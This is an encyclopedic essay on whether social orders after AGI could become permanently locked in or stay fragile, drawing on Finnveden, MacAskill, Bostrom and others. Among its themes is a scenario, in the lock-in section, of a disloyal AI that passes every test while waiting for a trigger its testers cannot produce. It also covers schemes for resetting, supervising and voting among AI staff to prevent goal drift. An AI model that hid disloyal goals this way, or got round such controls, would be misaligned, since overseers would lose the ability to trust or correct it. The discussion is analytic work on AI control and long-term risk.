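# Metastability and lock-in: will civilization after advanced AI settle into a permanent order or stay fragile?

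## What it means for a social order to be stable, metastable or locked in

Metastability and lock-in are two ideas about how long a social order could last once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A social order here means who holds power across a whole civilization, under what rules, and toward what ends. Social orders have changed almost constantly so far. Some writers argue that AGI could end this change and let one order last for millions of years. Others argue that any order after AGI would stay fragile and survive only as long as people or machines kept working to maintain it.

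Part of the difficulty is that "stable" can describe both a pyramid, which stands without anyone's help, and a moving bicycle, which needs a competent rider to keep it upright.

### A ball on a landscape

A civilization can be pictured as a ball on a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's position represents how the civilization is arranged. A disturbance is anything that shoves the ball, such as a war, an epidemic or the death of a leader. The slopes represent the pressures that act between shoves, which depend on which habits benefit people and which rules they find it in their interest to obey.

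Without a shove, the ball rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. That resting place is an attractor, a state toward which the system moves. The attractor's basin is the ground from which the ball would roll there. If the ball is pushed a little way up the side, it rolls back, but if it is pushed over the ridge, it ends up in a different basin and has no tendency to return. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle. A pendulum clock settles into a regular swing, and a society could settle into a cycle of boom and bust that repeats indefinitely.

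A metastable state survives small disturbances but not a large enough one. The term comes from physics, and diamond is a common example. Graphite is a lower-energy form of carbon at ordinary pressure, and diamond remains diamond only because an energy barrier keeps it from turning into graphite. Metastable states can also last extremely long. Nobody has ever observed the decay of one excited form of the tantalum nucleus, and physicists put its half-life at more than 21 million times the present age of the universe. A metastable social order could therefore last a decade or a billion years, depending on how large a disturbance it can withstand and how often larger ones occur.

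The usual measure of a social order's stability is its hazard rate, the chance per year or per century that the order ends, given that it has lasted until then. This rate can change over time. A new dictatorship might face high odds of a coup in its first year and much lower odds in its twentieth. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed argument that very long-lived institutions are feasible. It argues that if every year carries some fixed chance that society enters a stable state, we should expect society to enter one eventually. The same reasoning applies to leaving. If every year in a stable state also carries a fixed chance of escape, society will eventually leave it, and the argument shows only that society spends more of its time in the more stable states. For an order to be permanent, at least some states must have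 a hazard rate that is close to zero or keeps falling.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the image of a rolling ball to argue that past upheaval is poor evidence of future upheaval. A roulette ball moves unpredictably but always ends in one slot, and a ball crossing hilly country eventually stops in a valley. These balls stop because friction drains their energy and nothing replaces it, whereas societies keep receiving new pushes. MacAskill gives separate reasons to expect the pushes to die away, including technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no major technology remains to be invented. His argument depends on those reasons, because the analogy alone doesn't show that the pushes will stop. The analogy also leaves out changes in the landscape. A new weapon may push the ball, or it may flatten the ridge that kept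 the ball in place, so that the next small push ends an order that had looked secure for a century.

### Valleys and hilltops

If the ball is on top of a hill, the slightest displacement grows, because every direction is down. The ball can still stay there for a long time if someone nudges it back whenever it starts to roll. A social order that lasts only while effort goes into holding it in place is a maintained order.

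Free societies may be unstable without active correction. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a commentary on other people's work, relays the argument that they exist only in a narrow corridor between a despotic state and an absent one, and need constant adjustment to stay there. On that account, a drift toward either tyranny or disorder would tend to grow unless corrected, and elections, courts and a free press would provide some of that correction.

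A metastable order lasts without upkeep until a shock is large enough to push it into a different state, whereas a maintained order can end without such a shock, either because someone stops providing the upkeep or because the people who correct deviations come to want something else.

A social order that needs constant maintenance can still be locked in, if whatever maintains it is quick, powerful and never lets up. From the outside, such an order looks the same as one that is stable on its own. Much of the case for permanence relies on this kind of maintenance, with AI systems that enforce a constitution and check one another against stored copies of the original. MacAskill likewise regards it as a central case of lock-in when people in power shape society in a certain way and keep doing so. Those who expect permanence and those who expect fragility therefore disagree largely about whether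 the maintainer can weaken, be defeated, or slowly change its mind about which order to preserve.

### Three definitions of lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord's definition is the closest to ordinary speech. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes key aspects of the future as locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". On the landscape, the ball lies in a valley that nobody can get it out of. Ord sorts existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by which aspects of the future they lock in. The result may be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

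Whether change is almost impossible, as Ord's definition of lock-in requires, depends on whose options are counted. A ruler with total control might be able to abolish the regime's founding doctrine tomorrow by signing a decree, yet never do it. By Ord's wording the doctrine is not locked in, though the ruler's subjects would notice no difference if it were. The problem is worse with AI, because if engineers build a system to dislike amending a constitution, it is unclear whether the system is unable to amend it or merely unwilling. Finnveden and colleagues decline to use Ord's definition because it requires a list of which entities count and which options each of them has, and such a list is often hard to draw up.

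They define lock-in by uncertainty instead of ability. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if its eventual form was notably uncertain before then, and if only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. These probabilities are the ones an imagined observer would assign. The observer is far better informed than anyone alive and has watched millions of civilizations like this one, but still has to treat some things as chance, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people. If that observer would think it very likely that the ruler never signs, the doctrine is locked in.

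Human extinction passes this test. So does a future in which many independent groups send out waves of space colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The colonies could keep changing forever, but no common authority would govern them all. MacAskill makes the same point with a nearer example. Suppose someone builds an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that does what its makers intend, and either the United States or China then becomes the dominant world power. The form of government might change dramatically over time in either case, but which country became dominant could still matter for the very long run.

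Finnveden and colleagues admit that the uncertainty test fails to distinguish between two kinds of society. One might, in a rash moment, fix its current best guess about the good society for all time. Another might have debated its values for so long that it is unlikely to change them, while remaining open to doing so. Uncertainty has fallen in both cases, so both count as locked in. Ord's wording separates them, because the second society can still change course.

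MacAskill calls the uncertainty definition of lock-in the best he knows of, but he mostly avoids the term. The definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on early events that could have gone otherwise. He prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence", which requires that an effect could easily not have occurred, that it lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that it changes how good one should expect the distant future to be. A note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected series that includes the essay, adds that talk of "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting and may lead people to underrate how much they can affect the future without locking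 anything in.

The change of term makes a difference in the case of a newly installed world dictator, who might later cede power or, after long reflection, adopt quite different aims. The range of possible futures is still wide, so by the uncertainty test the future may well not be locked in yet. MacAskill still counts the takeover as clearly path-dependent, because it raises the chance of permanent entrenchment and makes extensive reflection less likely. His forecast for the century is also a matter of degree. He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly things might turn out, to shrink by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The drawback of this usage is that "is it locked in yet?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer. It may never have had a clear one, since Finnveden and colleagues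 themselves describe a society that grows more stable over hundreds of years with no sharp moment at which its values lock in.

None of these definitions requires an order to last forever. Finnveden and colleagues use the term "value lock-in" for a condition in which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to leave it. The condition can eventually end, but it must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. Their example is a lock-in that holds until Earth's descendants meet an alien civilization after a billion years. On the landscape, that is a metastable state in a very deep valley. An order can therefore be both metastable and locked in, and a proof that every order must end some day does not refute the claim that one order will last ten million years.

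### What exactly lasts?

A civilization has many features, and one may persist while another changes. MacAskill concentrates on values, including values that provide for their own revision, and considers their survival much more important than that of any individual or regime. His example of persistence so far is the liberal values in the United States Constitution, which have lasted more than 250 years in modified but recognisable form, through a long succession of governments. A regime can also survive while its ideas change. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that the replacement of one leader by another was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

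The lasting feature of a social order may be a procedure. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that is stable against everything except a few chosen sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution could change its decisions while keeping its way of making them. The lasting feature may also be a low level of danger. Groups that agree on little else might agree to permanently ban any weapon powerful enough to bring down civilization, and the ban could hold while governments and moralities changed. Conversely, a tyranny could keep its doctrine unchanged for ten thousand years while running a steady risk of destroying everyone.

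Whether a society counts as locked in also depends on how broadly one describes the feature that persists. A note in *Better Futures* gives the example of a common-sense utopia that lasts for thousands of years. Hardly anyone would call it locked in, but it qualifies if "state" means something as broad as "a decent society". A very strict description wrongly excludes a society trapped in endless boom and bust, because no single condition of that society persists.

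Even extinction, the clearest candidate for a permanent state, is permanent only in some respects. Humans would be gone for good, but MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization eventually. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if nothing on Earth did. Human extinction would therefore leave open whether there will be a civilization here. A claim that a social order will be permanent, or that it will remain fragile, is incomplete unless it specifies which feature of the order is in question.

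### Where the debate stands

Research on which orders could last is young. Much of the recent discussion has taken place at a series of workshops on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria". The first was held on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML, a machine-learning conference. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised it, according to Schaeffer's attendee notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, raised the questions of "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", and whether future civilizations have several qualitatively different basins of attraction.

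*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the call for applications to the second workshop (San Diego, 3 December 2025), assumed that advanced AI would be controllable or alignable and asked what should come next, including how to redistribute economic power in a politically stable way. A call for the third, scheduled for Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, used the original title and asked what good stable states people might hope to reach and whether any equilibrium preserves human values that do not help in competition.

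Few people have proposed answers. After the first workshop, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute (*David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*) that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He also wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. This is one organiser's opinion of a day of mostly short talks, and a good stable state could exist even if nobody has convincingly described one. MacAskill similarly complains, in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, that almost no one has set out a positive vision of society after superintelligence.

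Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists this claim about stability among the weakest points of the series and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

Writers who stress fragility seldom use the word "metastable", though it fits much of what they describe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is typical. It describes self-correcting mechanisms that have often restored a "workable equilibrium" when technology created a trap for society, and a "social homeostasis" that cognitively superior AI could disrupt. Homeostasis is active regulation, like the body's control of its temperature, so it is closer to the hand on the hilltop than to the valley. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification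 Dilemma* (2026) does use the phrase "metastable equilibria", but for the habits that groups of people fall into when they hand work to AI tools and decide whether to check the results. It also describes a "sociotechnical lock-in", in which the cost of leaving keeps users in a shared arrangement although it benefits each of them less and less. The paper is about the everyday use of AI rather than the fate of civilization over millions of years.

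## The case that AGI makes a permanent order possible

Every ruler who has tried to make a social order permanent has had to rely on people, who misremember instructions, have their own interests and eventually die. The case for permanence is that AGI would end this reliance. A ruling institution could store its goals exactly, give all its work to AI systems that share those goals, and prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Two writers made parts of this argument before Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worked it out in full.

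### Singletons and the problem of succession

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise leaves people alone. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and enough people enforced it to make joining worthwhile for everyone else.

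Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. He wrote only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it prevent internal challenges. He also argued that a bad one would be hard to escape. When a single country adopts ruinous policies, its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better, but under a singleton there would be no other countries.

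In a 2005 post on the economics blog Econlib, Bryan Caplan drew a similar worry from the history of totalitarian states, asking whether they were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a totalitarian state must therefore produce successors who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, it must either expose those successors to outside influences, which demoralises them, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. Caplan concluded that the political danger was movement toward world government, and that the technological danger was anything that helps solve the succession problem.

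In the finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance, which he admitted was a guess, that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008) and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. Neither he nor Bostrom explained in any detail how a regime could keep its supporters loyal for much longer than a human lifetime. AGI is supposed to supply that explanation.

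### Storing a goal as a mind

Finnveden and colleagues claim that, if AGI exists, people could preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information. They also claim that people could build institutions out of AI systems that would competently pursue those goals until something external stopped them or the goals required them to stop. Such an institution, they say, could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's leading powers backed its creation and gave it the means to defend itself. Human-level AI would be enough, though developers might need some time after AGI arrives to build systems that are stable in the right ways.

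Written rules are a poor way to store a goal, because the people who write them can't foresee every case. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology creates. A stored mind could answer such a question. It might be a whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of a particular person's brain, or an AI system trained to understand what an institution's founders meant by, say, "preserving democracy". The AI could question the founders at length about odd cases while they were still alive. Later officials could start up the stored system and ask it what the rule requires.

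Stored data decays because hardware faults occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset every copy to the majority value. Suppose a computer holds a petabyte of data, which is 8 quadrillion bits, and each copy of a bit has a one in a hundred billion chance of flipping on any given day. With three copies of each bit and a daily reset, nearly a million bits would be wrong after a billion years. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in that time would be about 3 in 100,000.

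Cleverer codes need less space than plain copying to achieve the same reliability. The noisy-channel theorem implies that engineers can make the chance of error in a long message as small as they like while increasing its length by only a small constant factor. Machines can also control errors in computation by performing each step several times and passing on the most common result. A calculation of *w* steps then needs only about *w* log *w* operations to keep the overall error rate constant.

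A meteor could still destroy the computer, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost. If each of five sites independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down on any given day, and any site that burned down was rebuilt by the next day, the chance of losing all five on the same day in a billion years would be about 0.04%. The institution could spread out its factories, energy supplies and AI software in the same way. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy it.

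### Staff who share the goal

Storing an institution's goal perfectly is useless if those who carry it out stop caring about it. Human institutions have to delegate to people with ambitions of their own, and a government can fall in a day if its army refuses to defend it. AI systems that shared the institution's goal would remove this weakness. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such systems may make mistakes, but assume that these would be accidents and that no system would deliberately try to bring the institution down. An institution can survive many accidents if it has spare copies of everything.

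Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the goals its makers intend. This is called the alignment problem. According to the argument for lock-in, a permanent order requires solving only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban competing AI systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and engineers could take as long as they needed to examine how each one works. The systems' values could also differ somewhat from their makers' values. For example, an AI system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could disagree with its makers about some borderline devices, as long as it stops the flagrant cases.

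Emulations of loyal humans would be a more direct route, since each would carry its original's values in full detail. But people care about themselves in particular, so two copies of the same person could come into conflict, each wanting its own happiness. The authors expect newly designed AI systems to arrive sooner than emulations and to allow more control. If alignment proves impossible, or nobody solves it in time, they think a world ruled by misaligned AI systems is more likely than a return to ordinary human politics.

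### Keeping the goal from drifting

Error correction protects a file against damage, but it doesn't stop a mind from changing because of what it learns, since the computer is working correctly when that happens. An AI official must keep learning to do its job. If its goals were stored in a separate file, learning wouldn't change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and the values of AI systems may be too. Goals also depend on concepts, so an AI system told to protect people might act differently if its concept of a person changed, even if its instructions stayed the same.

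Finnveden and colleagues' main proposed safeguard is to keep the original mind unchanged and restart it whenever a hard question comes up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, in place of the Supreme Court. The restarted judge knows nothing about events since it was stored, so someone has to brief it, and a slanted briefing could change the verdict. The institution would therefore restart several copies, give each the facts and arguments in a different order, and let them discuss both the verdict and the briefings. If the verdict depended on the order of the arguments, that would be evidence that something besides the original goal was determining it.

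For routine work, the institution could reset its AI systems to a tested state so often that they had little time to change. AI researchers would discover very little if they kept losing what they had learned, so they could keep their memories while less experienced copies approved each new insight or design. These copies wouldn't have to follow all the work, only judge whether the result was dangerous.

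Supervisors could also put an AI system through simulated crises and inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. A disloyal system might still behave well in every test while waiting for a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. The authors suggest supervising a system more closely whenever such an unprecedented input appears. They also hope for tools that read a system's intentions directly, and think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such transparency could eventually achieve it.

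Some arguments might keep changing the views of AI systems exposed to them. The institution could then build simple AI systems to recognise those arguments and shield the other systems from them. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy altogether, or halt technological development as well, to prevent dilemmas the founders had not considered. A civilization could survive a halt to technology for a few million years, but the halt might be fatal in the very long run, because a civilization that stops inventing before it can leave Earth will die with the planet.

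The authors concede that if everyone who thinks hard enough about ethics eventually reaches similar conclusions, only institutions that refuse to investigate some questions could hold on to a wide variety of values. They also concede that constantly resetting and interrogating AI systems might be a grave wrong if those systems can suffer, but they discuss these methods because unscrupulous rulers might use them.

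### What voting can fix

The institution could also have many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same case, then adopt the majority's verdict. If their errors are independent, meaning that one system's error doesn't make another's more likely, voting makes wrong verdicts much rarer. If each system is wrong 1% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong when two or three of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five systems, the probability is about 0.001%.

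Now suppose the copies also share a flaw that leads all of them to the same wrong answer in 0.1% of cases. In those cases the vote is unanimous and wrong, however many copies take part. The table gives the expected number of wrong verdicts if an institution makes one major decision a year for a million years.

| Copies voting | Independent errors only | With a shared flaw of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 11,000 |
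| 3 | about 300 | about 1,300 |
| 5 | about 10 | about 1,010 |
| 11 | less than 0.001 | about 1,000 |

Copies of a single mind are especially likely to share flaws because they have the same training. Giving them different briefings would make their errors less alike. But the more the institution varies its judges, the less certain it is that they all still hold the original goal.

Other parts of the argument also rely on independence. The calculation for stored bits assumes that each copy fails independently of the others, which Finnveden and colleagues consider fair for small hardware faults but not for larger events. Distant sites protect against earthquakes, but a faulty software update could reach all of them at once. Supervision fails if whatever misled a system also misleads its supervisor. Resets don't depend on independence, since they erase whatever a system has picked up, but they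 also restore every flaw in the original.

### Holding off disasters and rivals

The authors cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently destroying humanity or its civilization. If that rate stayed constant, civilization would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. They argue that a civilization run by AI systems would be much safer. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because dust blocks the sun and kills plants, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. Biological diseases wouldn't affect them. In one to two billion years the sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, but by then the institution could have spread to other solar systems.

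Human rivals and rival AI systems are a different kind of threat, because they can plan. For this threat, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution is already a "dominant institution", meaning that it has uncontested military and economic superiority. It would have to stop others from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, gaining power to match its own, or escaping into space to do either. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, if some arguments could corrupt its AI staff.

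In principle, the institution could assign an AI observer to every person. In 2022, eight AI chips that together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain could be rented for $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would cost several times the world's economic output. The authors expect such surveillance to become affordable, because the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and AGI could also make the world far richer. They doubt that watching people this closely would be necessary.

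Their main uncertainty about defence is cybersecurity. If power were very centralised, one successful hack might do damage everywhere, whereas a more divided world would contain it. Alien civilizations are the clear exception to the argument, since they might be stronger than the institution when the two first meet. By the models the authors consider best, this meeting is probably billions of years away.

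### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it didn't want.

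Their confidence also depends on how long the order would have to last. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an order could last that long in complete stagnation. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel, which means some technological progress, and unexpected physics might matter over such a period. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

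These claims are about feasibility. The authors do not predict that anyone will build such an institution, and they allow that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create one whose goal they couldn't later change. But they think a permanent order might not require such deliberate effort. Values might settle by default if people stopped dying of old age, no major technologies remained to be invented, and anyone could cheaply align AI systems that were equally effective whatever their goals.

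### MacAskill's further mechanisms

MacAskill builds on this work and argues that lasting effects are also fairly likely. One of his mechanisms is immortality. He argues that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, his regime could have lasted indefinitely, barring outside interference.

This would solve the problem of succession that worried Caplan, but a longer life alone might not add much. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, so the loyal copies matter more to MacAskill's example than Stalin's long life does.

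Rulers could also design the population. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AI systems, and their makers will be able to choose the systems' preferences. Parents might eventually be able to do the same for their biological children. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of the regime would not need to watch them. Karnofsky describes an even more controlled case, in which digital people live in a virtual environment that resets itself whenever some key feature changes.

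Even without a dictator, a generation could freeze values by designing its successors to share its own morality. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, that generation could end it without intending to.

People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become permanently certain of a faith, whatever the evidence. MacAskill expects that social pressure could lead more moderate people to make themselves unable to reconsider views that their community finds abhorrent. People could also change their preferences in ways they would have no motive to undo, for example by choosing to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep wanting this. These changes matter most for civilization if the people who make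 them also hold power for a very long time.

Technological maturity would also remove new technology as a source of change. New technologies have often upset established orders, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. Such shocks would stop once there was nothing left to invent, and they would become rarer well before then. Advanced AI could also forecast events well enough that rulers seldom lost power through their own mistakes.

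MacAskill's case doesn't depend on a single world ruler. Two countries could jointly build AI systems that enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other's military and police systems would do. A lasting balance of power is also possible if territory remains much easier to defend than to conquer. An order could also start out temporary and become permanent, because rulers could use each secure period to prepare a longer one. Self-interest might be enough to motivate them, since leaders who expected to live for thousands of years would have much more to lose by giving up power.

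MacAskill is not confident that any of these developments will occur. His estimate that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century is a personal view, not derived from a model. The standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 18%. By his estimate, most of what could make the far future better or worse would still be undecided in 2100.

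### Why preserving goals may be hard

Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* agrees that intelligent agents have a strong motive to protect their goals. It quotes AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of an arsonist who alters a book-loving agent to make it enjoy burning books. The agent would go to great lengths to prevent this, because its future self would destroy what it now values. Tomasik also compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course, which a wandering ball may eventually fall into but might never reach.

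Tomasik nevertheless leans toward thinking that goal preservation is hard. Advanced AI may be a society of many interacting systems, with no overall statement of goals that anyone could store. Computer minds are also much easier to edit than brains, so AGI might speed up goal drift unless there are vigorous efforts to prevent it.

Self-improvement adds another difficulty. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI system is guaranteed to go wrong if it modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct, because every change carries its own chance of failure. Even if that chance were one in a billion, the probability of at least one failure would be about 63%. Proofs would remove the problem, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could produce them for the hard-to-interpret learning systems he thought were the most plausible route to AGI.

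Finnveden and colleagues have a reply to much of this. Their institution could keep its AI systems at roughly human level and restart old versions whenever it had doubts, so it wouldn't have to improve itself a billion times. Only an institution without serious competitors could do this, because one with rivals would risk defeat if it stopped improving. Tomasik's doubts therefore apply much more strongly if no dominant institution ever forms.

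Tomasik raises another concern that a dominant institution would not remove. Even if civilization eventually fixes its goals, they may drift so far beforehand that the final values are almost completely alien to people alive today. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if, out of all the life that has existed on Earth, twenty-first-century humans were the ones whose values survived for billions of years. MacAskill would answer that this century is special because AGI will probably arrive in it. But that explains only why values could be fixed soon, and a permanent order remains possible whether it begins in fifty years or fifty thousand.

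### Locking in a reasoning error

An order could keep its goal intact and still work against it. For example, a civilization's permanent goal might be to create as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new kind of digital mind would be twice as happy for the same amount of energy. The argument is wrong, but all the civilization's AI systems share a weakness in reasoning that makes it convincing, so the supervisors, the restarted originals and the voters all accept it. The civilization then fills its territory with minds that feel nothing. The safeguards against drift would never detect the problem, because the goal hasn't drifted.

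Defenders of the permanence argument can reply that a civilization with millions of years could check its reasoning very thoroughly, by working through the same question from many starting points and having AI systems of quite different designs look for mistakes. This is a good answer for an order that remains open to revising its conclusions, but the more firmly an order protects them, the less it can benefit from such checks.

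A rigid order could instead try to avoid new arguments. It could confine most AI systems to narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics. But engineering often raises philosophical questions, such as whether a new kind of digital mind is happy. A filter that caught every misleading argument would also have to be immune to the arguments that could mislead the rest of the civilization.

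Finnveden and colleagues could accept all of this, because they argue only that a permanent order is feasible, and a civilization that pursues a mistake for ten million years has still lasted that long. The objection is stronger against the idea that anyone should want such an order. If the only dependable way to make a society permanent would forfeit 99% of the good it could have done, its founders would have a strong reason to accept some risk of change instead.

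## The case that any order after AGI stays fragile

The permanent institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has to be safe from attack and free of internal decay. People who expect any order after AGI to stay fragile doubt that an institution could be both, for three separate reasons. New inventions may make mass destruction easy. Complex systems may decay as they adapt to changing conditions. And AI may speed up events so much that an order faces more shocks in a year than older orders faced in a century.

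People who think an order could be permanent can answer each argument for fragility by saying that a civilization run by AI could restore itself from stored copies, replace its parts one by one, and repair its faults automatically. This answer works much better against some causes of failure than against others.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot un-invent a technology once it has drawn one.

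Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his scenario, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough. A government could ban research in nuclear physics, but scientists abroad would find the same method, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up electricity, and face execution on the spot for owning banned materials.

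Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

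Black balls could differ in how they cause devastation, and therefore in what would prevent it.

| How the technology causes devastation | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
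| Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, so that every state regulates its own people |
| The technology has a hidden danger, and its users trigger it by accident | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" | Caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

If weapons of mass destruction became easy to obtain, changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands, so he treats the required number as about equally likely to fall in each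 tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. Halving the number of attackers covers less than a third of one such range on a logarithmic scale, which gives the 5% to 10% reduction if the uncertainty spans three to six ranges.

### A remedy that leads to a controlled order

Bostrom also rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that watching everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

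States would also need some authority that could stop them from using a black ball against one another. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose order in an emergency would suffice. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these risks.

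Fear of fragility has therefore led to something much like the dominant institution in the permanence argument, which can watch everyone and has no rivals. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, loosely governed orders are metastable at best, but the hypothesis gives no reason to think that a tightly governed order would also fail, and it gives people a motive to build one. To show that *any* order stays fragile, one would also have to argue that the watchers would eventually miss something, decay, or turn the weapons on one another.

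Backups could limit the damage, but they don't remove the cause of this kind of fragility, because the dangerous knowledge would survive along with everything else. A machine civilization with copies of itself on many planets could rebuild a copy that was destroyed, and a virus that killed every human would leave the machines running. This helps little if the order exists for the sake of humans, since nobody can currently restore a dead population from a file. Backups also fail against any weapon that can reach all the copies before they can respond.

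### Safety that needs constant renewal

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would give whoever uses it. He thinks most discussion focuses too much on machines escaping control. Even an obedient system could help its users find what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive technologies that would end humanity. In *Which Future?* (2026), he says superintelligence would very likely find some.

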